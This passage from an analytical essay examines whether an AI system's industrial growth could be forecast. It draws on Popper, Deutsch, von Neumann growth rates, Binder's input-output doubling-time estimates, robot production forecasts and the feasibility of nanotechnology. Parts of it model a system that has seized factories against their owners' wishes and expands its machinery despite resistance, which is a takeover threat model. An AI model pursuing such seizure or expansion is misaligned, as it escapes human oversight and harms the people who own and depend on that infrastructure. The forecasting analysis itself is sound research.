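This is a problem for strong unpredictability, because a system that improves itself deliberately has to expect, without knowing its successors' moves, that they will do better by its own standards. If it can justify that expectation, at least one kind of forecaster can predict results without knowing the designs. If it can't, it takes a risk with each generation, and a cautious system might test each successor at length or stop, which would slow the growth. Even if the system can make such forecasts, people might not be able to match them, because the system would know its own code and have far more computing power. The principle also covers only successors that think better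 than their designer. The system can simulate a new kind of motor as thoroughly as it likes, so it may well know the third-phase machines in detail before it builds them, even though people don't.

### Popper on future knowledge

The argument from undiscovered knowledge is older and doesn't need a superintelligence. Karl Popper, a philosopher of science, published *The Poverty of Historicism* in 1957 as an attack on theories, Marxism above all, that claim to have found laws by which history unfolds. *Can we predict the future course of history?*, a blog post on the book, reproduces the argument from its preface:

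1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no scientific theory of historical development that serves as a basis for prediction.
5. So historicism, Popper's name for the search for such a theory, has a mistaken aim.

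The argument depends almost entirely on step 2. Popper defended it by saying that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". For example, if somebody in 1957 had known how the Internet would work, people would already have had that knowledge in 1957. He conceded that this wasn't a logical proof, but said he had one, which he published in 1982 in *The Open Universe*. The proof aims to show that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. Roughly, a machine that has worked out its next result already has the result, so the forecast can't come first. This resembles Vinge's Principle, except that here the mind is forecasting itself.

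David Gordon, a philosopher at the Mises Institute, thinks Popper's conclusion is true by definition. In Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History*, he argues that "future knowledge" here just means knowledge that people will have and we lack, so of course we lack it. He compares Popper to a professor who tells a class that they won't know some of the answers in an exam, because nobody can know the answer to a question they don't know the answer to. The professor's reason is true, but it doesn't show that the exam contains any such question. Gordon himself expects a great deal of unforeseen knowledge, but he objects that Popper presents this expectation as logic when it is an extrapolation from history. The objection hardly matters for the third phase, since premise 2 of the argument for unforecastable growth already assumes that the system will use methods people don't know.

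Gordon also mentions, without relying on it, that some people at the start of the twentieth century foresaw television without knowing how to make a set. H. G. Wells likewise foresaw atomic bombs in a 1914 novel. Popper's argument doesn't rule out such forecasts, because a person can know that somebody will find a way to do something without knowing the way.

Popper claimed to refute prediction only so far as the growth of knowledge may influence events, and he left room for conditional predictions, including those of economics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that natural science mostly makes conditional predictions, of the form "if X happens, Y will happen". Astronomers can predict the date of an eclipse unconditionally because they know the solar system's present state and because the system is isolated, stationary and repetitive. Popper thought modern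 society had none of these three properties.

Acquired machinery lies somewhere in between. A factory that builds more of the same robot repeats itself, although its mines and power lines connect it to the rest of the world. Machinery that the system keeps redesigning isn't stationary, so Popper's argument applies more strongly to the third phase than to the second. The argument still allows conditional statements such as "if each machine makes one copy of itself per year, and the materials last, the stock doubles every year", but forecasters would have to find out whether copying takes a year.

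### Deutsch and the forecast of 1900

The physicist David Deutsch, an admirer of Popper, gave an example of the argument in *Against Bayesianism*, a conversation with Joe Walker. He imagined somebody trying in 1900 to forecast how the world would produce its energy. Scientists had only just discovered radioactivity and didn't know that it could yield useful power, so the forecast would have left out nuclear energy. Deutsch added that even if a magical source had told the forecaster about nuclear power, the forecaster might have concluded that fossil fuels would fade by the middle of the century and that carbon dioxide wouldn't build up. That would also have been wrong, because nobody in 1900 knew that an environmental movement would turn against nuclear energy.

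This example shows that forecasters can miss a technology, but leaving out nuclear power would have done little harm to a forecast of total energy supply, because it supplied roughly 6% of the world's primary energy in 2000. Thomas Malthus is a better example for Deutsch's side, because the knowledge he lacked changed the growth rate. He argued in 1798 that food production couldn't keep pace with an unchecked population, and he had no way of knowing about synthetic fertiliser, which now helps to feed something like half of humanity.

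Deutsch goes further than Popper's five steps by ruling out probabilities too. In a passage quoted in Zender's online notes, he writes that no good explanation can predict the outcome, "or the probability of an outcome", where new knowledge will significantly affect events. He told Walker that scientists can calculate the chance that an object from the asteroid belt will hit the Earth, because they have a good explanation of how those asteroids move, but they can't do this for objects from outside the solar system. On this view, a forecaster of the third phase can't even pass Nielsen's test of giving unequal probabilities to the outcomes.

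That seems too strong. Suppose someone offers a bet at odds of 100 to 1 on whether a commercial fusion power plant will be running by 2030, and lets the other person choose a side. Hardly anyone would be indifferent. Most people would probably bet against the plant, because power stations take years to build even after somebody knows how, and that reason doesn't require guessing at discoveries. Deutsch could accept the reason and refuse to attach a number to it. But he would then be accepting a good deal of forecasting and calling it explanation, since building times affect the growth of any stock of machinery.

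Deutsch also said that nobody can know which parts of the future new knowledge will affect. People might one day decide to move Mars, for example, and then today's calculations of its orbit would be wrong. But he said that moving Mars would take an extreme change in the human condition, whereas people are already changing the atmosphere. A forecaster of machine growth can also judge how much each outcome depends on new knowledge. Like the orbit of Mars, the amount of sunlight that reaches the Earth depends little on it, while the time a machine takes to copy itself depends on it more.

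Walker brought up a passage in Deutsch's book *The Beginning of Infinity* that seemed to promise immortality within a few lifetimes. Deutsch replied that a claim with a date on it would be prophecy, and that if he had put it that way, he shouldn't have. He was willing to defend the claim that no known law of biology or physics limits the human lifespan. By the same standard, he would let a forecaster say what third-phase machines could do but not how soon they would do it, even though he believes that people can in principle understand anything that has an explanation.

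### Whether discovery keeps a steady pace

The natural reply to Popper and Deutsch is that the pace of discovery can be regular even when its content is unpredictable. On the morning of 19 September 1994, Andrew Wiles was about to give up on his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem when he suddenly saw how to repair it. Nobody was better placed to forecast the date of that discovery, and he would have got it wrong. But a forecaster of growth may not need the date of any one discovery, just as a life insurer doesn't need to know which of its customers will die next year.

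Whether growth can be forecast without predicting individual discoveries depends on how many discoveries matter. If useful improvements to a kind of machine arrive independently, at an average of 100 a year, the number in any given year will usually be between 90 and 110, though nobody can say beforehand what any of them will be. If growth instead depends on a kind of big breakthrough that comes once a decade on average, there is a 37% chance that the next ten years bring none and a 26% chance that they bring two or more. Learning curves, the regular fall in a product's cost as more of it is made, suggest that some industries have been closer to the first case.

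The improvements also have to be roughly independent for luck to average out, and in an intelligence explosion they aren't. If each year's discoveries speed up the next year's, the effect of a lucky or unlucky start grows over time.

Popper had an answer to people who relied on a regular pace. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he distinguished laws, which hold universally, from trends, which are facts about particular times and can stop or reverse when the conditions behind them change. He didn't deny that trends exist or are useful to watch, but he argued that a trend needs an explanation before anyone can base an unconditional prediction on it. This seems right, and it matters more here than in most forecasting, because nearly every trend in the history of technology depended on people doing the research, and a takeoff would remove that condition.

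People also pick out trends when they look most impressive. In the 1998 discussion, Chislenko observed that forecasters had focused in turn on population, energy use, expansion into space and computing power, and that each time all of world history seemed to lead up to that particular explosion. He also recalled calculating with his son how soon the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years.

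Computer chips show how an explanation can improve on a trend. The clock speed of Intel's processors rose from 5 megahertz in 1978 to about 3 gigahertz in 2003, doubling about every 2.7 years. Around 2000 the company was talking about reaching 10 gigahertz within about a decade. Then the rise nearly stopped because faster chips ran too hot, and two decades later the fastest desktop processors had only about doubled the 2003 speed. Extrapolating the curve gave no reason to expect this, but someone who knew how much heat a square centimetre of silicon gave off, and how much a fan could carry away, had good grounds to doubt that chips would reach 10 gigahertz.

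## How fast known machinery could reproduce itself

A forecaster can estimate the growth of factories from measured quantities, as with the limit on processor speeds, instead of extending a curve. Building a machine takes materials, power and other machines, and government statisticians have measured how much of each. For the second phase, when a system uses the machinery it has acquired to build more of the same, a forecaster can use these figures to estimate about how many months the stock would take to double if the system controlled certain equipment and used it in a certain way. Popper accepted conditional forecasts of this sort.

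### The von Neumann growth rate

Suppose a robot can assemble another robot in a month. The number of robots won't double every month for long, because the robots will run out of motors, and then of the steel and electricity needed to make them. Sustained growth depends on how long a whole set of industries would need to build a second set. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate this in the 1930s. The von Neumann growth rate is the fastest rate at which an economy can grow with given production methods if it reinvests all its output.

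The calculation needs to know what each industry uses up from the others, how much equipment it ties up, and how quickly that equipment wears out. All the output of a year has to go somewhere, so:

x = Ax + Dx + Bx′ + c

Here x lists the yearly output of every industry. Ax is the goods that industries use up in making other goods, such as the steel in a car. Dx is replacements for worn-out equipment. Bx′ is new equipment, which depends on x′, the speed at which output is rising, and c is what people consume. To find the fastest growth, set c to zero and let every industry grow at the same rate g, so that x′ = gx. Then:

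(I − A − D)x = gBx

I is the identity matrix, which leaves x unchanged. The left side is the output left after industries replace everything they used up or wore out. The right side is the equipment they need to expand at the rate g. If every industry depends on the others, only one mix of industries satisfies this equation with positive output in every industry, and that mix determines g.

In a simple example, an economy has two industries, materials and machinery. For each dollar of yearly output, the materials industry uses up 20 cents of materials and needs $2 of installed machines. The machinery industry uses up 40 cents of materials and needs $1 of installed machines. Machines wear out at 10% a year.

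If the machinery industry makes $100 of machines a year, it needs $40 of materials. The materials industry has to make $50 to deliver that, since it uses a fifth of its own output. The two industries then tie up $100 of machines each, or $200 in total, of which $20 wear out every year. That leaves $80 of new machines for expansion, and 80/200 gives a growth rate of 0.40 a year. The doubling time is 0.693/0.40, or about 1.7 years. (New machines start work at once and help to build others, so a rate of 0.40 multiplies the stock by about 1.5 in a year.)

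The same calculation gives the growth rate under other conditions. If both industries run twice as many hours, they need half as many machines for the same output. The stock falls to $100 and, if machines wear out with age rather than use, yearly wear falls to $10, so the growth rate rises from 0.40 to 0.90. At the original hours, the rate drops to 0.20 if people take half of the $80 for themselves, or to a little under 0.33 if every new machine takes six months to reach its place and start work.

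### The calculation for the United States

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, did this calculation for a real economy in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). He combined US government input-output tables, which record what 398 sectors buy from one another, with official figures on each sector's equipment and how fast it wears out. He assumed that AI and robots do all the work and that no other technology improves.

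The economist Wassily Leontief developed such tables in the 1930s. In a shorter essay, *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder recounts that Leontief used them in 1945 to project U.S. steel needs in 1950 and came within a couple of percentage points. This is only one success, but the forecast covered five years in which the country switched from wartime to peacetime production.

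Binder's main figures assume emergency staffing, which means that plants run around the clock, as in a wartime mobilisation, and stop only for things like maintenance and cooling. He begins with free labour and then adds one cost after another:

| Costs included so far | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None (labour is free) | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Robots and computing | 0.79 | 11 months |
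| Dearer mining and energy | 0.70 | 12 months |
| Construction and delivery lags | 0.59 | 14 months |
| Consumption | 0.32 | 26 months |

At today's staffing levels, the final growth rate is 0.23 per year, a doubling time of three years. If every plant ran continuously, the rate would be 0.57 per year, a doubling time of a little over a year.

The price of robots makes little difference because they earn it back quickly. Binder assumes a body that costs $30,000 and does work worth $30 an hour. Working almost continuously, it would produce about $260,000 a year and earn back its price in six weeks. The cost of computing is much less certain. Binder uses Joe Carlsmith's estimate that a computer doing 10¹⁵ operations per second is probably enough to match a human brain, but the plausible range spans a factor of 10,000. When Binder makes both robots and computing ten times as expensive, the growth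 rate falls from 0.79 to 0.46. His essay calls the effect of such an increase insignificant, which is hard to reconcile with these numbers, although doubling every 18 months would still be very fast.

For mining, Binder doubles the equipment that mines and oil fields need per unit of output. Metals matter little. The copper content of mined ore has fallen from about 2% in 1900 to 0.5% today, but the growing economy consists largely of steel, and iron ore is plentiful. Oil is a bigger problem, because people have already extracted about half of all recoverable oil, and Binder estimates that the rest couldn't build an economy five times the size of today's. Replacing fossil fuels entirely gives a growth rate of 0.50 with nuclear power, or 0.45 with solar panels and four hours of battery storage, before allowing for lags. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* objected that four hours is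 nowhere near enough for a reliable supply, and Binder agreed. So the 0.70 in the table is probably optimistic beyond the first two doublings.

Construction delays reduce growth more in a fast-growing economy than in a slow one. An economy growing at a continuous rate of 0.8 a year becomes almost five times larger in two years, and equipment that sits on a building site for those two years adds nothing to that growth. Binder assumes an average wait of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. Since materials arrive gradually during construction, a six-month average wait corresponds to a project of about a year. Most factories take one to two years today, though Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days. Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives each sector its own lag, which changes the result only from 0.63 to 0.68.

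The last step in the table assumes that people choose between consuming now and consuming more later as standard economic theory predicts, and so reinvest a little over half of what they could. One of Binder's readers doubted that they would reinvest even that much, since factories exist to serve customers, and asked who would buy a car every other day. Others replied that automated factories can keep supplying one another, and that an arms race has no natural limit. The reader's doubt is reasonable as long as people own the machines. But a system that has acquired machinery and is trying to get more has no reason to share the human taste for consumption, so 0.59 seems a better guess than 0.32 for the second phase.

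The figures don't depend much on the choice of country. Binder repeated the free-labour calculation with coarser tables for 18 industrial countries. After excluding Britain and Ireland because of faulty data, he got rates from 0.39 for Germany to 0.68 for France, with 0.54 for the United States.

### Getting to that speed

All these rates describe an economy that already has the ideal mix of industries, which no economy has today. Construction makes up about 5% of American output and machinery about 1%. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, they make up almost 20% and 17%. Binder thinks correcting the mix first would take several years. In his model of the transition, electricity generation takes about four years to double and two more to double again.

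Chips might delay the transition further. One reader argued that doubling the output of advanced chips every year would be very hard with current technology, because the sector is complex and its equipment takes a long time to arrive. Binder replied that chips make up too small a share of all equipment to slow the growth, but said he hadn't investigated this in detail and that a bottleneck could be hidden inside one of his larger sectors.

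The weakest point of the calculation seems to me to be its assumption that twice the dollars buy twice the chip plants. An input-output table represents a plant only as a dollar value of buildings and machines. If only one company can make a particular machine and needs years to train its staff, the table leaves that out. Cotra's remark that AI companies already strain TSMC's capacity points to the same difficulty. The problem would be worst at the start, before a system had learned to do such work itself, and might disappear later.

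### Two estimates for robots

In a Forethought research note on the industrial explosion, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar estimated in two ways how fast the number of robots could double if AI could control them as well as people control their bodies. The most recent doubling of the world's stock of robots took six years.

Davidson and Hadshar began with factories. American manufacturers produced about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with about $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment, so they would need about two years to produce as much value as those buildings and equipment are worth. Davidson and Hadshar then assumed that very capable AI managers could cut this time by a factor of two to four, to a year or less.

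Their other method asks how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. A robot that works day and night and matches the best workers would do about $240,000 of work a year. It might cost $100,000, so it would pay for itself in five months. Doubling the number of robots that quickly would require building new factories in weeks, at enormous cost, so they raised the estimate to between one and two years. They then halved it because AI would also replace the human designers and managers whose salaries are part of the robot's price. They put less weight on this method. The main text gives a doubling time of about a year, while the appendix ends with "a few years, rather than months or decades".

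This is close to Binder's result, but the agreement isn't independent evidence. Davidson and Hadshar thank Binder for pointing them to the factory method, and they take their figures from the same government agency he used. Their method is in effect his equation with a single industry, leaving out wear and the mines and power stations that factories depend on.

Jean-Stanislas Denain and Yann Rivière of the research group Epoch AI started instead from current robot production. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (2026), they estimate that companies made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, a number that had been doubling every six months. They distrust this trend because it starts from almost nothing and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. Production of four-legged robots (81,000 in 2025) doubled every ten months, and production of robotic arms (570,000) doubled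 every eight years.

If robots suddenly became good enough for most manual work, demand for them would be almost unlimited. One way to estimate how fast production could then grow is to look at past surges in demand, mainly from wars. American fighter plane output grew by a factor of 1.25 a year before the Second World War mobilisation and 2.8 a year during it. In the most comparable cases, the yearly growth factor was multiplied by 1.4 to 2.2. For drones, wheeled robots and robotic arms, that would mean doubling times of 10 to 16 months.

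They also looked for parts that would run out. The world already makes cameras, batteries and bearings in such large numbers that they are not a problem. The tightest limit is precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor lift a heavy limb. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, and a humanoid needs six, so current capacity would allow at most 500,000 humanoids a year, even if all the reducers went to them. Makers could expand, since reducers don't need the clean rooms that chips do, but new factories take six to nine months to build in China at best, and two years or more in most Western countries.

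If demand surged at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. They expect output of about 200,000 a year at the start of the surge, so reaching 5 to 10 million would mean doubling output every six to eight months.

### Why the estimates differ

Surprisingly, the report with the least ambitious assumptions has the shortest doubling time. Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary people run the factories, and they mostly set aside the possibility of robots building robots. Binder assumes that robots do all the work around the clock, but still gets a longer doubling time of 14 months.

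The humanoid robot industry can double every six months because it is small enough to use only a negligible share of the world's steel, motors and electricians. An economy that doubles as a whole must also double its steelworks and power stations, with no outside supply to draw on. As robots become a large part of the economy, their growth rate should fall toward the von Neumann rate.

On Denain and Rivière's numbers, full automation would still be some way off in 2030. Binder estimates that one robot working continuously replaces about four full-time workers, so 10 million robots would do the work of at most 40 million people. The world has more than 3.5 billion workers, so the robots would be a big industry but would add only about 1% to the world's labour each year.

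Davidson and Hadshar get a shorter time than Binder's 14 months mainly because they assume AI would run factories much better than people do. Binder assumes AI workers are no better than human ones, only cheaper and able to work at night. It is hard to say whether a superintelligence could double a factory's output without changing its machines. Some gain seems likely, given how much productivity varies among firms in the same industry today. I would be surprised by a fourfold gain in a steelworks that already runs day and night, because the time its furnaces need would still limit output.

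### The pace of everyone else

In *Comments on Vinge's Singularity* (1998), the philosopher Max More argued that a superintelligence couldn't change the world single-handedly. It would need money, it would have to wait for the results of experiments, and it would mostly have to work at the pace of slower organisations. He pointed out that businesses had used computers for decades before they reorganised enough to show clear productivity gains. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". Hanson made a related point in Finney and colleagues, arguing that there have always been more ideas than people can put into practice, and that the speed at which society absorbs changes has long limited growth.

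Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make a modern version of the argument in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They accept that advanced AI will transform society, but expect human and organisational change to limit the pace more than AI's abilities do. *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier paper by Narayanan and Kapoor, puts the major economic effects decades away because inventing a method, turning it into products and getting people to adopt them all take time.

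Vinge answered in 1998, in a reply to another critic, the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford. Benford had written that anyone who passed through the Singularity would still need to deal with the rest of humanity to command physical power. Vinge thought it plausible that such beings "would soon have their own infrastructure" and wouldn't depend much on the people left behind. His reply to More only referred back to his reasons for expecting a very fast transition, and added that he hoped for a slow one because it would be much safer.

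A system that controlled a thousandth of the world's industrial equipment, in the right proportions, and doubled it every 14 months would need ten doublings, or nearly 12 years, to match today's world industry. If it started with a hundredth, it would need almost eight years. It could grow faster by buying from the rest of the economy or by seizing more of it, but buying would make it depend again on the slow partners that More described. With known machinery, then, Vinge's reply works over years. Changing everything within weeks would require a different kind of machinery.

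More wrote that physical changes would take time unless full-blown nanotechnology and robotics appeared before the superintelligence did. Binder's calculation starts from fully capable robots, so to that extent the two are discussing different situations.

Binder replies more directly to the modern version. He thinks that slow adoption delays the explosion by a few years at worst, and that AI workers will spread more like newly arrived skilled labourers than like cars or railways. If one state bans the robots, he argues, the factories will move to a neighbouring one. This is a decent argument that the growth eventually happens somewhere, but it is weaker on timing, and a forecaster who wants a date for the first doubling still has to guess how long governments and companies will hesitate. Kapoor and his co-authors are also talking about a society that chooses to adopt AI. A system that had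 taken control of factories against their owners' wishes wouldn't have to wait for companies to approve purchases, though it would probably face more forceful resistance. In the balance equation, losing 10% of the machines each year to sabotage or seizure has the same effect as an extra 10% of wear, and takes roughly 0.1 off the annual growth rate.

### The conditions attached

Full automation is the most uncertain assumption in the calculation. Economists use the term weak links for tasks that machines can't yet do and that hold back everything else. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, argue from the history of American growth that weak links would restrain explosive growth. Binder replies that growth could continue for some time if only a few remained. If people still have to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 can move to that one, and production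 can grow 20-fold before it runs short of labour. At 14 months per doubling, that leaves about five years to automate the rest.

Freed workers help only if they can do the remaining task. Many of them could drive a lorry, but Lee says only particular people know how to keep a chip plant's most delicate machines in tune, so even a large number of freed workers wouldn't help much there. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) reviews the arguments on both sides. Its conclusion still seems right that growth ten times faster than today's is plausible if AI can replace human labour broadly, but that nobody should be highly confident of it.

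Assuming full automation, the forecast rules out some doubling times. Binder's economy takes six months to double even with free labour, no lags, no consumption and every plant running every hour of the week. So a system that relied on known machinery, and had to reproduce all of it, could not double its industry every month. A doubling time of ten years would need an obstacle that the tables don't contain, such as a government that stopped the growth or a weak link that nobody could fix. The resulting range is much narrower than a month to a decade, and estimating it doesn't require knowing what the system is thinking.

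It also requires that production methods stay as they were in the 2017 tables. The von Neumann rate is the upper limit on growth for an economy that keeps those methods, and Binder treats it as a lower limit for one that improves them. Some improvements are so easy that they would come almost at once. A mine without miners, for example, doesn't need lunches, offices or vehicles with cabs, so it can produce the same ore with less equipment. Binder expects the assumption of unchanged methods to fail within a few doublings, because by then the system would be building machines of its own design and the tables would no longer supply the values of A, B and D.

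## Nanotechnology built directly or through intermediate machinery

Nanotechnology is the standard example of machinery that the 2017 tables can't describe. It centres on the assembler, a proposed molecular-scale machine that would build products, possibly including copies of itself, by bringing reactive molecules together in exactly the right places. Chemists mostly can't do that today, so they mix ingredients, heat them, and rely on random collisions. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), compares this to building with Lego by shaking a bag of bricks.

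An assembler would work mostly with carbon, hydrogen, oxygen, nitrogen and silicon, which air, water and sand can supply, and it could make its own solar cells. If that worked, a system would no longer have to double its mines, steelworks and lorries along with its robots. Most of the rows in Binder's tables would drop out of the calculation, so the 14-month doubling time would no longer apply.

### Why small machines could copy themselves quickly

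A stock of machines can't double faster than it can process its own weight in materials, and small machines can do this faster than large ones. Suppose a robot arm a metre long moves its hand at one metre per second, so it crosses its reach in a second. An arm 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre) long would cross its reach in a millionth of a second, even if its hand moved ten times more slowly. If each arm carries a tenth of its own weight per trip, the large one moves its own weight in ten seconds and the small one in a hundred-thousandth of a second.

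K. Eric Drexler, the engineer who made assemblers famous, estimates how fast a factory could make the parts for a copy of itself in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015* (2015). A device that moves molecular parts at 10 centimetres per second, with the parts one nanometre apart, could carry out 100 million reactions per second. Drexler divides this rate by 100 to allow for everything else a factory has to do. He concludes that a metre-sized factory with enough energy and cooling could make the parts for another one in about 1,000 seconds (17 minutes), slightly less time than *E. coli* needs to divide.

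The arithmetic is correct. A device that performs a million operations per second, each adding one atom, adds a billion atoms in 1,000 seconds. A solid diamond cube 100 nanometres across contains about 180 million atoms, so a device of that size could make five or six times its own bulk, which leaves material for the frames, pipes and motors that a factory also needs. But the calculation assumes that the devices run at this speed with few mistakes, and the heat they give off might well limit their speed.

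### What Drexler proposed, and what he dropped

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler described "replicating assemblers" that would build things, including copies of themselves. He argued that sensibly designed ones would need specially prepared materials and so couldn't survive in the wild. Popular accounts left out this requirement, which led to the idea of "grey goo", a swarm of tiny self-replicating robots that consumes the world.

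Drexler later decided the design was bad. Drexler (2006), in *Engines of Creation 2.0*, the anniversary edition, calls it needlessly complex and inefficient, and says there is "simply no need" for tiny self-replicating machines. His technical book *Nanosystems* (1992) replaces them with desktop factories. In these, huge numbers of specialised devices, fixed in place as on a production line, join molecules into small blocks, and larger devices join the small blocks into bigger ones. He thinks a 10-kilogram factory of this kind could make 10 kilograms of products in hours or less.

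He also denies that he ever proposed a machine that could make anything. He used the heading "universal assembler" in 1986, but wrote in the same book that assemblers wouldn't be able to build everything that could exist. A nanofactory would be general in a weaker sense, because it would contain many specialised devices and could make whatever its programming language could describe.

Nanotechnology factories could multiply quickly even if no single device inside them can copy itself, because a factory's products could include the parts of another factory. Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist, has designed one way of doing this. If a factory can make its own weight in a few hours, the number of factories can double in a few hours. But a factory stays in one place and needs power, cooling and a supply of purified chemicals, so it is much easier to find and switch off than a swarm of self-copying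 devices.

### Two routes to the first assembler

Researchers would have to build the first assembler with tools that aren't assemblers. On the direct route, they would use the scanning probe microscope, which moves an atomically sharp needle across a surface. In 1989, researchers at IBM used one to write the company's initials with 35 xenon atoms. Researchers hope to progress from moving atoms around on a surface to stacking them in three dimensions, and eventually to building a working machine. A needle that placed one atom per second could build a million-atom device in 12 days, but it would need more than a million billion years to make a gram of carbon, so this route depends on the first device being able to help make others.

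Merkle and the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas organised an attempt at this in the early 2000s, called the Nanofactory Collaboration. They planned first to place atoms on diamond, then build complex structures, run many tools in parallel, and finally put a factory together. They hoped to finish the first three stages by 2023 and to have factories on sale by 2030.

The other route uses intermediate machinery, meaning simpler machines that people or AI systems build in order to make the assembler. Drexler favours this route, and his version starts with biology. Engineers can already design strands of DNA that fold into a framework of a million atoms, and proteins that attach to chosen points on it. In the interview, he suggests using such parts to make a molecular "3D printer" that works in water, moves in steps of about a nanometre, and builds objects from ready-made blocks, including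 better printers made of stiffer materials. Because water moves the blocks around without conveyors, Drexler would keep it for as long as possible and replace it only gradually. The last machines in the series would be dry factories made of hard materials. He describes the series as a gradient from soft materials, where design is difficult and manufacture is fairly easy, to hard ones, where design is simple but nobody can yet make the product.

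The machines have to become stiffer because heat makes their parts move. If a spring of stiffness s holds the tip of a tool, heat moves the tip from its intended position by about √(kT/s), where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature, a tip held with a stiffness of 0.1 newtons per metre moves about 0.2 nanometres, which is more than the distance between neighbouring carbon atoms in diamond. A tip held 100 times more stiffly moves a tenth as far, and could pick out a single atom. Drexler accepts that the early printers would be too flexible for that, so they would have to place larger blocks.

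Another possible route is to start with large machines that build smaller ones. In a 1959 lecture reprinted in Drexler's anniversary edition, the physicist Richard Feynman imagined mechanical hands that make hands a quarter of their size, which then do the same. Starting from hands 10 centimetres long, ten generations would reach about 100 nanometres. Feynman saw that each generation would need finer precision than the previous one could provide without extra work, and that very small parts would stick together.

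### What laboratories have managed

The Nanofactory Collaboration produced a good deal of theory. Freitas, Merkle and their colleagues simulated a tool tip, with two germanium atoms at its key bonding point, that would place a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. In an early simulation, the tip pulled the pair back off the surface four times out of five. In a later, more detailed simulation, it succeeded every time. They also found that two loaded tips would fuse if they touched, which is a problem for a plan that requires enormous numbers of tips side by side.

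Only one experimental group joined. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, had criticised the idea in a 2004 debate and then agreed to test it. His group worked on diamond for ten months from 2008 and got a few blurred images of the surface. On silicon, researchers can often repair a blunt needle by pushing it gently into the sample. Diamond is too hard for this, so the group had to move the needle to a piece of metal to repair it, then move it back. Nobody could have learned this from the simulations. The group switched to silicon, where it used a needle to flip atoms back and forth, and the collaboration gradually ended in the 2010s. In 2023, Moriarty said that nobody had yet used a needle to assemble even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure.

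Richard Jones, a British physicist who has argued with Drexler's supporters for two decades, reviews a 2025 book by Adam Becker in *The enduring appeal of superintelligence, superabundance, and eternal life*. He sees "close to zero progress" since 2005 towards Drexler's version of nanotechnology. He contrasts it with the kind he favoured, which imitates biology and has delivered a covid vaccine. Protein design has also advanced a lot, and it won David Baker a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. So researchers have made progress at the soft end of Drexler's gradient and hardly any at the hard end. That is mildly encouraging for the intermediate route, though so far they have mostly learned to make medicine, not machines that build stiffer machines.

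### The dispute over feasibility

Jones doesn't say that nanofactories are impossible, and he is wary of saying so about anything the laws of physics allow. But he earlier listed six challenges for them, and he has seen little progress on these since. The surface atoms of a very small piece of diamond may rearrange themselves, so a gear might not keep its designed shape. Heat makes parts shake and bend, which is a problem for machinery that depends on a close fit. Small machines have a lot of surface for their volume, so friction may turn much of their energy into heat. The interior has to stay free of stray molecules while raw materials go in and products come out, and the machinery also needs a motor that works under those conditions. The last challenge is finding a path from present technology to nanofactories.

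Several of them are engineering questions that a much better engineer might solve, and a few may go away with a different material. Still, they show why a successful calculation for one part is weak evidence that the whole machine will work, since every part has to work at once.

The usual reply appeals to biology. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that algae are solar-powered factories about a thousandth of a millimetre wide that can double in number in less than a day. Each one contains ribosomes, which string amino acids into proteins according to genetic instructions. Ribosomes are about as general as a factory that makes only proteins can be. Jones accepts the core of this argument and credits Drexler with seeing early on that cells show complex nanoscale machines are possible.

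It is less clear whether cells prove anything about dry factories. In a 2003 debate with Drexler, the Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley argued that enzymes and ribosomes need water, and that living things don't make steel or silicon crystals. Yudkowsky and Soares answer part of this by pointing out that proteins can build things that aren't protein, such as bone and wood. They add that natural selection would have trouble finding a tiny arm that places single atoms, because every intermediate form has to be useful and an arm is useless until it is complete. This is a good explanation of why nature might lack such arms even if they are possible, but it isn't evidence that they are possible, since nature would also lack them if they weren't. Biology does show that fast, self-copying machinery can run on sunlight and common chemicals, and whether the machinery is made of diamond may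 not matter much for forecasting growth.

Some of Drexler's defenders blame politics for the lack of progress. Drexler writes that the organisers of the US National Nanotechnology Initiative, a multi-billion-dollar programme that began in 2001, made molecular manufacturing a taboo subject. According to Jones, the engineer Josh Hall thinks that a billion dollars a year for a decade would have made it work. Jones agrees that the American establishment treated Drexler unfairly, but replies that Europe, Japan, Korea and China had no part in the quarrel and that one of them would have built the technology. His reply is persuasive against the claim that ten billion dollars of routine work would have been enough, but it is weaker evidence that molecular manufacturing is infeasible, because governments everywhere avoid expensive projects with a small chance of working.

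Outside reviewers have been cautious. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, which uses Drexler's newer name for the technology, finds little consensus about whether it is feasible, or how and when it might be developed. In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council examined the calculations in *Nanosystems*, including those for error rates, speed and efficiency. According to Drexler, it found that these "can be calculated in theory, but not predicted with confidence". He counts this as a victory, and after years of ridicule it was one, but it is also a reason not to use his 1,000-second figure in a growth forecast.

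The record supports Anissimov's view that building nanotechnology directly is too speculative a way to get infrastructure quickly. The choice between robots and nanotechnology is less stark if the system builds intermediate machinery first, because it would probably need robots to run its laboratories before it had anything smaller.

### What a forecaster can keep

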